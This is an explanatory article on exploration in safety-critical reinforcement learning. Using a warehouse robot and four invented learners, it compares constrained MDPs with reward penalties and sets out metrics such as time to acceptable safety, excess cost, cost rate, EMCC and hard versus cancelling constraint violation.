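# Exploration efficiency in safety-critical reinforcement learning: how fast an agent becomes acceptably safe, and how well it finally performs

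## Learning by trial and error under a safety limit

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving a numerical score, called the reward, for the outcome. The agent has to work out which actions are right from the rewards, whereas in supervised learning a program learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answer. Reinforcement learning has produced superhuman play in Go and other strategy games, and engineers also use it to control robots.

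Exploration efficiency usually means how much an agent learns from a given number of trials. In safety-critical settings, such as driving, medicine or the control of machinery near people, a bad trial can injure someone, so measuring efficiency must also include the harm done during learning.

### The loop of state, action and reward

A warehouse robot, for example, must deliver goods quickly without hitting people. Ten times a second, it reads the state, which includes its own position, speed and load, and the positions and movements of the people around it. It then chooses an action, in this case a speed and a direction, which leads to a next state and a reward. If the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, and on chance, the set-up is a Markov decision process, the standard model in the field.

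People have to design the reward that the agent learns from. *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (2026) gives a simulated warehouse robot a reward that is typical for driving to a goal. The agent gains reward in proportion to how much closer it gets to the goal, loses some when it hits a wall or a shelf, and loses a little as time passes.

The example is stylised. *CARVS* (2026) describes fulfilment centres whose robots already detect and avoid people reliably, and its model treats collisions as negligible. However, *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario* (Farrell, Li and colleagues, 2025) still calls the safety of workers in shared warehouses a critical challenge. The robot here is a harder case because it has to learn from its own experience to keep clear of people.

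The agent's policy, written $\pi$, is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and learning means changing the policy. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, here one delivery. The return is the sum of the rewards collected in an episode. Because the return depends partly on chance, the agent tries to maximise the expected return. The horizon is the number of steps over which the agent adds up rewards.

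Often the sum gives later rewards less weight, by means of a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives numerical examples of discounting. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, so delay reduces the reward's value. With steps of a tenth of a second, $\gamma = 0.95$ corresponds to looking about two seconds ahead. That would be a poor choice for the warehouse robot, because a delivery one minute away is 600 steps off and its weight would be less than one ten-trillionth. At $\gamma = 0.999$ the weight is about 0.55. If the designer discounts harm too, then at $\gamma = 0.95$ a collision five seconds away counts for only 8 per cent of a collision now.

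### Why the agent has to explore

At the start, the agent does not know which actions lead to high return. If it always takes the action that looks best so far (the greedy choice), it may settle on a slow route because it never tried the fast one. So it must trade off exploitation, which is taking the greedy action, against exploration, which is sometimes taking an action that looks worse to learn whether it is better.

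In ε-greedy, the simplest exploration method, the agent takes the greedy action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and a random action with probability $\varepsilon$. Suppose the robot has ten possible commands, one of which is full speed ahead, and $\varepsilon = 0.05$. At ten decisions a second, it makes a random choice every two seconds on average and randomly picks full speed about every twenty seconds, even if someone is standing in front of it.

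More sophisticated exploration methods don't automatically help under a safety limit. Murphy describes exploration bonuses, which are extra rewards for actions the agent has rarely tried in a given state. These bonuses make learning more systematic, but they also reward the agent for taking the actions whose danger it knows least about. This lack of knowledge, which more data would reduce, is called epistemic uncertainty.

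The robot can study some dangers harmlessly, for example by learning its braking distance in an empty aisle. But it can learn how people react when a loaded robot comes round a corner only by operating near people, unless someone gives it that knowledge beforehand. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this the safe exploration problem and treat it as a natural consequence of trial and error, because agents will sometimes try dangerous things while learning.

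### A budget for harm

To state what "safe" means, researchers add a second signal to the loop. Beside the reward $r_t$, the agent receives at each step a cost $c_t$ that counts unsafe events. For the robot, let the cost be 1 whenever it has a near miss, say by passing within half a metre of a person at more than walking pace, and 0 otherwise. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) then asks for the policy that solves

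$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big], \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big].$$

The agent must maximise expected return while keeping expected cost per episode at or below $d$, a safety budget chosen by a person. With $d = 0.01$, the robot may have one near miss per hundred deliveries on average. A policy that stays within the budget is feasible, whatever its return, so a robot that stays parked has a feasible policy even though it delivers nothing. If even the safest policy has an expected cost above $d$, the problem has no solution. The difference between $d$ and the safest policy's expected cost, called the Slater constant, measures how much room the budget leaves.

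Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) base their account of the whole subfield on this model in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*. One weakness of the model is that the budget limits only an average. A limit of $d = 0.01$ allows a policy with one near miss in every hundred deliveries, but also one with no near misses in 999 deliveries and ten in the thousandth. Ray and colleagues list stricter variants for cases where this matters: a limit on the probability that total cost passes some level, a limit on the average over the worst outcomes, or a separate limit for every state.

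### Why cost stays apart from reward

An alternative is to use a single signal and subtract a penalty from the reward for each near miss. Suppose a delivery adds 10 to the reward and a near miss subtracts 100. The policy with the highest return will then take the crowded shortcut whenever that yields more than ten extra deliveries per near miss. The size of the penalty alone doesn't show how many near misses there will be.

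Ray and colleagues raise two objections to penalising unsafe behaviour. First, no formula converts the safety level a designer wants into the right penalty in a way the designer could check before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. Second, even a penalty that yields a safe policy at the end does not guarantee safe behaviour during training.

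Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, sharpen the first objection with a small example in which no penalty works. The variable $x$ runs from 0 to $\pi/2$ and can be read as a robot's speed, from parked to full speed (the robot is added here). The task loss is $\cos x$, so faster is better, and the danger is $\sin x$, which must not exceed 0.5. The best permitted speed is $x = \pi/6$. Replacing the limit with a fixed penalty $c$ means minimising $\cos x + c \sin x$. The minimum is at full speed for every $c$ below 1 and at $x = 0$ (parked) for every $c$ above 1, and no value of $c$ gives $\pi/6$.

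An agent that may randomise could also toss a coin before each delivery to decide whether to drive flat out or stay parked. This gives an average danger of exactly 0.5 and a lower average loss than $\pi/6$ does. But the fixed penalty does not single out this policy either, because at $c = 1$ every mixture of the two speeds scores the same, including always driving flat out.

Even when a suitable penalty exists, finding it can take many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues needed seven full runs to find an acceptable coefficient when they trained a neural network to meet a target for sparsity (the share of its connections that are switched off). Their experiment did not involve safety, but a robot learning on a real warehouse floor would have had near misses in each of those seven runs. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) is closer to the robot's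 case. It reports grid searches on a navigation task with seven penalty weights per rule, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. With a single easy rule, to keep looking at a marker, every weight produced a compliant agent. When a second rule was added, to stay out of lava that lay in the way of the task, most of the trained policies either broke the rules or navigated badly.

Penalties have their defenders, and part of the defence holds up. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) proves that a large enough penalty does make the optimal policy safe, under stated assumptions, and gives the size. An agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives $-C$ at every step from then on. The optimal policy then avoids danger whenever a safe action exists, provided that

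$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}.$$

Here $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest reward per step, and $H^*$ is the largest number of steps that can pass between an accident becoming unavoidable and the accident itself. If the robot earns between 0 and 1 per step, $\gamma$ is 0.95 and $H^*$ is 20 steps, $C$ must exceed only about 1.8. But setting $C$ this way requires knowing $H^*$, which depends on how the robot and the people around it move, and finding the optimal policy requires knowing those dynamics too.

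*Safe Value Functions* (2021) also shows that sufficiently large penalties can work, but warns that an arbitrarily large one may spoil exploration. *CSPO* (2026) adds that large penalty coefficients can make the learned behaviour overly cautious. The guarantees for large penalties concern the optimal policy, reached at the end of learning, and *Safe Value Functions* explicitly does not address safety during learning.

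*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023) argues, in contrast, that constraint-based methods have to visit unsafe states to estimate costs that occur rarely. This criticism is fair, though it applies equally to any penalty that an agent discovers only by incurring it. It does show that the constraint $J_c(\pi) \le d$ is not enough, because it defines which policies are acceptable but not how an agent can stay among them while it learns. Ray and colleagues concede this, and they also discuss the criticism that a designer can get the cost function wrong as easily as the reward. For example, if the cost function omits blocking a fire exit, a limit on cost won't prevent a robot from doing so.

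Separating the safety limit from the reward gives the limit a stated level. People can check whether a policy meets a limit such as "at most one near miss per hundred deliveries," and anyone who relaxes it has to change a visible number. Lowering a penalty coefficient also loosens the safety requirement, but Ramirez and colleagues point out that it can pass for routine tuning. They still think a penalty may be better for a soft preference, such as a smoother ride for the parcels.

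### Where the learning takes place

How much this matters during training depends on where the agent gets its experience. In a simulator, the robot can run into simulated people without hurting anyone. The agent can also learn from recorded data, such as logs of human drivers steering the same vehicles. This causes no new harm, but the agent cannot try actions that the logs lack. The agent does harm while it learns only if it trains on the real system, where every trial has real consequences.

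Learning in the first two places can still lead to harm later. If simulated people step aside more readily than real ones, the robot will first encounter the difference when it is deployed, and any learning it does from then on happens on the real system. In 2019, Ray and colleagues expected training to move from simulators into the real world because human behaviour is hard to simulate. Some real-world learning is already quick. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) reports that mobile robots learned to navigate safely within 15 minutes of training, using a human-in-the-loop method.

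Agents also differ in what they learn from experience. A model-free agent directly learns a policy or the value of its actions. A model-based agent learns to predict how the world will respond to its actions and uses those predictions to plan, which can reduce the number of real trials needed when trials are expensive or dangerous.

Comparing how well agents learn requires separate measures for two questions. The first is how soon, and after how much harm, an agent reaches the point from which every later policy stays within the budget. The second is how high its expected return is once learning has levelled off. For example, suppose two robots learn on the same warehouse floor. One moves slowly from the first day, never exceeds its budget, and never finds the fast route. The other has sixty near misses in its first month and then becomes both safe and quick. A chart of return against time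 would show the second robot as the better learner but leave out the near misses.

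## Ways to measure how quickly and how safely an agent learns

Comparing the two warehouse robots takes several measures because each leaves something out. Four invented learners illustrate what the measures miss. Each learner trains for 10,000 episodes of 100 steps, with a budget of $d = 1$ per episode. Each step spent in a near miss adds 1 to the cost. All costs are expected values under the agent's current policy, so luck doesn't affect them.

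| Learner | Cost per episode at first | Length of that phase | Cost per episode afterwards | Final return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 200 episodes | 0.5 | 80 |
| B | 4 | 2,000 episodes | 0.5 | 100 |
| C | 1 | all 10,000 episodes | – | 70 |
| D | 60 | 100 episodes | 0.5 | 90 |

In the formulas below, $\pi_k$ is the policy the agent runs in episode $k$, and $K$ is the total number of episodes.

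### The finished policy

Final return is $J_r(\pi_K)$, the expected return of the last policy, provided that learning has levelled off by then. B does best on this measure. Its 2,000 episodes at four times the budget do not affect the result, because final return measures only the last policy.

Final cost, $J_c(\pi_K)$, shows whether the finished policy is feasible, and it is for all four learners. But A, B and D have the same final cost, 0.5, and all three look safer than C, even though C is the only one that never went over the budget.

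A low final cost can also mean that the agent does very little. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tested simulated driving with an extra reward from a model that compares images with text. On the hardest tasks, the share of episodes ending in catastrophe fell from 31.6 to 19.4 per cent. However, in 28.6 per cent of the new method's episodes the car incurred no cost and earned very little return, against 5.2 per cent for the baseline, so passive behaviour may explain part of the improvement. One remedy is to compare reward only among methods that meet the cost limit, as *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. Under this rule, a robot that never moves would meet the limit but rank last on reward.

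Final figures also vary a lot between repeated training runs. For *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained eight methods 20 times each on eight tasks. With two runs per method, the 95 per cent confidence interval was about ±90 per cent of the mean. It narrowed to ±40 per cent with three runs and ±22 per cent with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower after three runs than after 20 because the first three happened to give similar results.

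### When the agent becomes safe

Time to acceptable safety is the number of episodes after which every later policy stays within the budget:

$$T_{\text{safe}} = \min\{\, n \ge 0 : J_c(\pi_k) \le d \ \text{ for every } k > n \,\}.$$

This is the position of the last episode outside the budget: 200 for A, 2,000 for B, 0 for C and 100 for D. For these four learners, looking for the first episode within the budget also works, since none of them goes back over it later.

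In real training runs, an agent often goes back over its cost budget after first getting within it. Many methods raise a penalty on cost while the agent is over budget and lower it afterwards. *CSPO* describes how this penalty lags behind the agent's behaviour, so that the agent swings between unsafe and overcautious. Suppose an agent first gets within the budget at episode 50, goes over it again at episode 60, and keeps swinging until episode 3,000. Someone who used the first safe episode as the measure would declare the agent safe 2,950 episodes too early.

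The stricter definition can be applied only in hindsight, and only up to the end of the run. It also gives a trivial violation the same weight as a terrible one. If B exceeded the limit by 0.01 in episode 9,000, its time to acceptable safety would jump from 2,000 to 9,000. On a real system, people see only the costs of single episodes, and a feasible policy can have a bad episode by chance, so deciding that the last violation has passed requires statistical analysis.

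*CSPO* uses the name "time to safety" for a different quantity, the average number of epochs (rounds of training) from the start of a violation to the return to the budget. The fifth learner could do well on this measure if each of its violations was short. *CSPO* also reports reward preservation, which is how much return the agent keeps while it recovers, and violation frequency, which is the share of epochs over the limit after the first 30 per cent of training. All four invented learners would have a violation frequency of zero, since even B is within the budget after 20 per cent. Excluding early training makes sense for judging how stable a method is late in a simulated run, but on a real warehouse floor it would leave out the period when all the harm occurs.

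### How much harm the agent does on the way

D becomes safe in half the time A needs, but at 60 near-miss steps per episode. To capture this, excess cost adds up everything above the budget and gives no credit for episodes below it:

$$E = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(0,\; J_c(\pi_k) - d\big).$$

For A this is $9 \times 200 = 1{,}800$, for B $3 \times 2{,}000 = 6{,}000$, for C 0, and for D $59 \times 100 = 5{,}900$. D becomes safe sooner than A but does more than three times as much harm above the budget.

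Tomilin and colleagues use a version that divides by the length of training and by the budget, which would give 0.18, 0.60, 0 and 0.59. A value of 0.60 means that the cost exceeded the budget by an average of 60 per cent over training. They pair it with reward efficiency, the area under the training return curve, scaled by the best final return on the task. An agent scores high if it reaches a good return early.

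Both measures showed things that the tables of final results could not. In one task, a simulated two-legged figure had to run without breaking a speed limit. Four constrained methods all ended within the budget, but three had exceeded it during training, and the fourth barely learned to run. Across the eight tasks, P3O had the best average reward efficiency but also the most cumulative violation on nearly every task, so choosing a method by how fast its return rises would have meant choosing the one that was usually the least safe in training.

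Excess cost can also hide how severe the violations were. It is almost equal for B and D, although B was slightly unsafe for a long time and D was extremely unsafe for a short time. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports the violation rate, which is the share of training episodes over the limit, separately from the violation magnitude, which is the average overshoot in those episodes. B has a rate of 0.2 and a magnitude of 3, while D has a rate of 0.01 and a magnitude of 59. Multiplying rate by magnitude gives the excess cost per episode.

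In measured results too, methods with similar excess costs can exceed their budgets at different rates. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two methods, A-Lag and Safe AD, on a simulated four-legged robot. A-Lag exceeded its budget in 18.4 per cent of episodes and Safe AD in 35.6 per cent, but both had an excess cost of about 2.2 because A-Lag's overshoots averaged about 12 and Safe AD's about 6. On another simulated robot, A-Lag had the lower mean cost but exceeded its budget more often. This can happen because the budget varies between deployments, and a cost that is within a loose budget can exceed a tight one.

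The cost of the worst episode, $\max_k J_c(\pi_k)$, is 10 for A, 4 for B, 1 for C and 60 for D, so D stands out immediately. But this measure ignores how long the danger lasted, so B looks mild. Averaging over the worst tenth of episodes is a compromise, and gives 2.4 for A, 4 for B, 1 for C and 6.45 for D. B now scores worse than A, reversing their order, and the learners themselves don't determine which measure is right.

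### Cost rate and the Safety Gym protocol

When Ray and colleagues wrote in 2019, there was no agreed way to compare safety during training. Some researchers looked at plots of cost and preferred the method with fewer or smaller spikes, while others counted how often the agent entered an unsafe state. Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among obstacles, and recommended three figures for every training run:

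- the average return of the final policy
- the average cost per episode of the final policy
- the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs during training divided by the number of steps:

$$\rho_c = \frac{\text{sum of all costs in training}}{\text{number of steps in training}}.$$

Their ranking places every agent that ends over budget below every agent that ends within it. When two agents end within budget after training for the same length of time, one dominates if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is at least as good on the other measure.

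Ray and colleagues want the safety measure to cover all of the agent's experience, not only separate test runs. They argue that a lower cost rate then means that the agent did fewer unsafe things. If engineers switch off an ε-greedy robot's random choices for testing, for example, the tests will miss the times it randomly moves at full speed during training. Tomilin and colleagues compute their cumulative violation from evaluations of the policy, so it may miss harm that the agent does only while exploring.

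They also chose to count costs below the budget, which they call potentially controversial. Their reason is that equal sums of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk, wherever the budget lies. With this rule the four learners look rather different:

| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final return | 80 | 100 | 70 | 90 |
| Final cost | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Time to acceptable safety (episodes) | 200 | 2,000 | 0 | 100 |
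| Excess cost | 1,800 | 6,000 | 0 | 5,900 |
| Total cost | 6,900 | 12,000 | 10,000 | 10,950 |
| Cost rate | 0.00690 | 0.01200 | 0.01000 | 0.01095 |
| Worst episode | 10 | 4 | 1 | 60 |

A now dominates C, with a higher final return and a lower cost rate, even though A ran at ten times the budget for 200 episodes and C always stayed within it. This ranking is defensible if every near-miss step carries the same chance of injury, because A's 6,900 near-miss steps are then less harmful than C's 10,000.

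The case for excess cost assumes that reducing cost below the budget no longer matters. Ray and colleagues make the same assumption when they argue for constraints in general, saying that safety requirements usually have a saturation point past which lower cost doesn't make a system usefully safer. This is in tension with their reason for counting every cost. For near misses with people, total cost seems the better guide to harm, since a worker hit during a near miss is no less hurt because the budget permitted it. Excess cost is more useful for judging whether the agent stayed within its limit.

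Cost rate also depends on when the run stops. Until episode 3,800, C has a lower total cost than A. If A trained for 100,000 episodes instead of 10,000, its average cost per episode would fall from 0.69 to about 0.52, even though its first 200 episodes would be the same. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a much longer run can average away early harm, and that a run with large swings in cost can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

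### Long unbroken stretches of danger

None of these measures depends on the order of unsafe steps within an episode. At ten steps a second, D's 60 unsafe steps could be 60 separate brief moments too close to someone, or six seconds in a row.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose a metric for this, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). They take each episode $\tau$, find its longest run of consecutive steps with a cost, $d_\tau^{\max}$, and divide by the episode's length $l_\tau$. Within each batch $D$ of episodes that the agent collects between updates, they keep the highest value, and then they average over batches:

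$$\text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\max_{\tau \in D} \frac{d_\tau^{\max}}{l_\tau}\right].$$

They calculate this separately for each third of training, so that safe behaviour later doesn't mask early violations. They can also average only the batches with the highest values, to focus on the most prolonged violations.

Eckel and colleagues' motivating example has two paths around a circular forbidden zone. The paths have similar total costs, but the longest unsafe run is 8 steps on one and 3 on the other. Any measure based on sums or averages gives them similar scores. Eckel and colleagues argue that the path with short unsafe runs is less harmful, and more useful for learning because it follows the edge of the zone, so the agent learns where the boundary is.

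In their experiments, two methods called CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate, 0.11, on the hardest version of this task. But in the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50. This means that in the batches that count towards the score, WCSAC's agent typically spent about half an episode in the forbidden zone without leaving it. WCSAC's final policy was still the safer one, with a cost of 0.01 against CPO's 8.28 and a limit of 5, so an agent can evidently explore dangerously and end up safe.

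CPO collected ten episodes per batch and WCSAC only one. The highest of ten values tends to exceed a single value, so the comparison is, if anything, unfair to CPO, and EMCC isn't strictly comparable between methods with different batch sizes.

Dividing by episode length helps when episodes can end early. In a task where a hopping robot can fall over, TRPO-Lag had a lower cost per episode than SAC-LB early in training, partly because its episodes were much shorter, but TRPO-Lag's EMCC was higher (0.85 against 0.76). A low EMCC does not prove that an agent is safe, however. On some versions of the circle task, TRPO-Lag learned to drive straight through the forbidden zone by a short route. Nine unsafe steps in a 50-step episode gave an EMCC of only 0.18, although the cost of 9 was well over the limit of 5. Eckel and colleagues therefore advise reading EMCC together with the cost curve.

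### Regret

Theoretical work usually measures performance by regret, the shortfall against the best feasible policy $\pi^*$. Simple regret looks only at the final policy, and cumulative regret adds up the shortfall over all episodes:

$$\text{simple} = J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\pi_K), \qquad \text{cumulative} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\pi_k)\big).$$

Simple regret is the best return possible within the budget minus the agent's final return. If the best possible return is 100, simple regret is 20 for A, 0 for B, 30 for C and 10 for D. It leaves out the same information as final return.

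Cumulative regret also depends on how fast an agent learns. Suppose each learner's return levels off when its cost does. A then adds 20 to its regret in each episode from episode 201 onwards, for a total of 196,000. B could earn nothing for its first 2,000 episodes and finish with a regret of 200,000, about the same. A small permanent shortfall can therefore add as much regret as a long, unproductive start.

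Neither kind of regret includes cost, and unsafe behavior can even lower cumulative regret. A robot that takes the crowded shortcut may earn more reward than the best safe policy, and its negative regret in those episodes offsets the positive regret from slow ones. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) avoids this by replacing negative terms with zero before adding them up. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) instead measures regret while requiring that, with high probability, every episode stays within the cost limit. To make this possible from the first episode, it assumes the learner already knows one safe policy.

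### When safe episodes pay for unsafe ones

A similar kind of offsetting affects the measure of safety itself. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, pair regret with a constraint violation that, in the notation used here, is

$$\text{CV}(K) = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k) - d\big)\Big).$$

This measure differs from excess cost only in taking the maximum after the sum, so episodes below the budget offset episodes above it. A exceeds the budget by a total of 1,800 in its first 200 episodes, then stays 0.5 below it in each of the next 9,800, or 4,900 in total. The sum is $-3{,}100$, so the violation is 0. The violation is $6{,}000 - 4{,}000 = 2{,}000$ for B, 0 for C and $5{,}900 - 4{,}950 = 950$ for D.

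A now looks as safe as C. D would too after another 1,900 episodes, and B after another 4,000. Any learner that settles strictly below its budget will eventually reach zero, however much harm it did at the start. The cost rate also lets later episodes below the budget offset earlier ones above it. Ray and colleagues note that the average training episode met the budget if $\rho_c$ times the average episode length is at most $d$. A passes this test with 0.69.

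There is a good reason for the formula, though. Liu and colleagues mainly want to know how many episodes an algorithm needs before it can output a good policy. Their algorithm returns a mixture $\bar\pi$, which picks one of the $K$ training policies at random and follows it for the episode. The return and cost of the mixture are therefore averages over training, so that

$$J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\bar\pi) = \frac{\text{Regret}(K)}{K}, \qquad J_c(\bar\pi) - d \le \frac{\text{CV}(K)}{K}.$$

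Cancellation is correct for judging this output policy. A's mixture has an expected cost of 0.69, so it is feasible. In one episode out of fifty, it would still run a policy that costs 10, but a limit on the average allows this. The formula is unsuitable for judging the harm done during training, because driving carefully afterwards cannot undo a collision.

Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, make this objection and say that they do not consider such behaviour safe in practice. Liu and colleagues credit the stricter alternative, hard constraint violation, to Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020). It takes the maximum inside the sum and is the same quantity as excess cost. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) compares the two measures, calling them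 "cancel" and "hard" violation, and notes that hard violation is never smaller. A proof that hard violation stays low therefore also shows that cancel violation stays low, but the reverse doesn't hold.

A limit on hard violation also limits the number of bad episodes, as *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) explains. Each episode that exceeds the budget by at least $\varepsilon$ adds at least $\varepsilon$ to the total, so a total of $E$ can include at most $E/\varepsilon$ such episodes. For A, with a total of 1,800, at most 200 episodes can be over by 9 or more, and 200 is the actual number. If the total grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the share of such episodes shrinks towards zero. A cancelling total of zero doesn't limit the number of bad episodes, because enough good ones can offset any number of them.

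### What recent papers report

Theoretical papers from 2025 and 2026 measure constraint violation both with cancellation, where safe episodes offset unsafe ones, and without it, which is called hard violation. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) defines both measures. It proves a guarantee on hard violation when the constraints are drawn from a fixed distribution, but only a guarantee with cancellation when they may change arbitrarily between episodes. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) first proves a bound with cancellation, then bounds hard violation by changing the algorithm so that its internal tally counts only positive estimated violations.

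Some experiments also still use the cancelling measure. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) averages the cost over 48 episodes at a time, adds up the differences between these averages and the limit over the whole run, and only then replaces a negative total with zero. Safer episodes can therefore offset bad ones both within a group of 48 and across groups.

Experimental papers still give priority to the return and cost of the finished policy. Tomilin and colleagues base their main comparison on these and put the measures of training in an appendix. *CSPO* first reports return and cost averaged over the last 100 epochs, then its recovery measures. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scales the return between the lowest and highest known for each task and divides the cost by the budget, so a cost above 1 is a violation.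 Final figures are reasonable there because the agent learns from recorded data and does no new harm while it learns.

*Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) measures its violation rate on separate test runs. Its training score adds the task cost to the safety penalty, so an improvement could come from better task performance or from fewer collisions. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* comes closer to what Ray and colleagues asked for because it reports the average cost over all training episodes, along with the violation rate and magnitude.

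*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) uses two simpler measures. The goal count is the number of training episodes in which the agent reached the goal, and the safe goal count is the number in which it also broke no constraint. A robot that never moves scores zero on both, while a reckless robot's goal count grows faster than its safe goal count. If the environment changes and a safe route becomes longer, the return changes but the counts remain comparable. However, the safe goal count excludes an episode with one violation just as it excludes an episode with sixty, so D's first 100 episodes would score no worse than 100 of B's.

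## Why the speed of reaching acceptable safety matters

B ends with the highest return of the four learners, but A gets within the budget in a tenth of the time and with less than a third of the excess cost. The case for preferring A rests on four claims:

1. Some of the learning has to take place on the real system.
2. Good performance later does not undo harm done while learning.
3. The harm grows with the time the agent spends over its budget.
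4. Real deployments end and their surroundings change, so the agent may never reach its final level, or may not keep it.

Each claim fails in some settings, and where one fails, final return regains some of its importance.

### What simulators can take over

Engineers can often move the dangerous part of training into a simulator. Suppose B has 90 per cent of its unsafe episodes in simulation and the last 200 on the warehouse floor. Its real excess cost is then 600, a third of A's if A learns entirely on the floor, so here the simulator matters more than the speed of learning. If A also has 90 per cent of its unsafe episodes in simulation, it has 20 on the floor and an excess cost of 180. The faster learner therefore still has the lower real excess cost when both simulators are equally good.

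However, the tenth of the episodes left for the floor covers whatever the simulator represents badly, which for this robot probably includes how people react to it, so it is not a random sample. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet new situations once deployed, however carefully it was trained in a laboratory. This argument is more convincing for a robot that works among people than for a machine in a closed cell.

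A Mars rover cannot rely entirely on advance data or remote supervision. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) simulated one using satellite height maps with a resolution of one metre, accurate to about a quarter of a metre. Signals from Earth took 16.6 minutes, long enough for the rover to drive about 20 metres. It therefore had to learn the finer shape of the ground itself and decide where to go without waiting for advice.

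If engineers freeze a policy before release and their simulator is accurate, reaching acceptable safety slowly only takes more computing time. The evaluation should then depend mostly on final return and final cost.

### Time over budget and harm per episode

A fast learner can do more harm per step than a slow one, as D does. D is unsafe for 100 episodes, and its overshoot would have to fall from 59 to 18 for its excess cost to match A's 1,800. Time over budget is therefore a good guide to harm only among learners with similar overshoots.

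People learning a dangerous skill often limit the harm a mistake can do, even if they then need more attempts. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a novice with a radio-controlled helicopter who lifts it barely off the ground, puts it down again, and stays low enough that it would still land safely if switched off. Before practising on snow, a driver goes somewhere wide and open.

The warehouse robot could likewise drive at walking pace for its first weeks. If this cut B's cost while learning from 4 to 1.5 per episode, its excess cost over 2,000 episodes would fall from 6,000 to 1,000, which is less than A's. Slow driving may teach the robot less about fast driving, which could lengthen the unsafe phase, but that phase would have to last 3,600 episodes for B's excess cost to match A's.

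C never exceeds its budget, so its time to acceptable safety is zero. It is slow only at earning reward, so it doesn't contradict the value of reaching acceptable safety quickly. An agent can be acceptably safe from the start if, for example, it begins with a cautious policy that engineers already know to be safe.

### Whether a better final policy repays its early harm

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) observe in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* that classical reinforcement learning agents accept any short-term loss for a long-term gain. They consider this infeasible where a single unsafe action may break the system or harm its surroundings. Someone who prefers B could reply that its mistakes are near misses, most of which injure nobody, and that its better final policy eventually makes up for them.

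To test this reply, let $w$ be the number of units of return that weigh as much as one unit of excess cost. B has 4,200 more units of excess cost than A and earns 20 more per episode once both have settled. The number of settled episodes B needs to make up the difference is

$$N = \frac{w \times 4{,}200}{20} = 210\,w.$$

With $w = 10$, B needs 2,100 settled episodes and breaks even at episode 4,100.

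This ignores any difference in return while B is still learning, which can matter more than the harm. If B earns nothing in its first 2,000 episodes while A earns 80 per episode from episode 201, B falls behind by another 144,000 and needs 9,300 settled episodes to catch up. If B instead earns 100 per episode from episode 201, it makes up 36,000 of the 42,000 before it is safe and needs only 300 more episodes to make up the rest. Like cumulative regret, counting return during learning can favour an agent that takes unsafe shortcuts.

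The result also depends heavily on $w$. In a run of 10,000 episodes, B has 8,000 settled episodes, so under the simple assumption it breaks even only if $w$ is at most 38. Measuring the robot cannot determine what $w$ should be. If one near-miss step in 10,000 injures someone, then $w = 10$ equates an injury with 100,000 units of return, or 1,000 of B's later deliveries. Anyone who would not accept an injury in exchange for 1,000 deliveries needs a larger $w$, and B then takes longer to break even.

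### Deployments that end or change

B's advantage comes only after it has settled, so the deployment has to last long enough for B to make up its earlier shortfall. If the company replaces its robots after 3,000 deliveries, B has 1,000 settled episodes and recovers 20,000 of its 42,000 shortfall at $w = 10$. If the company replaces them after 2,000, B is over budget for the whole deployment and the company gets no benefit from its final return of 100.

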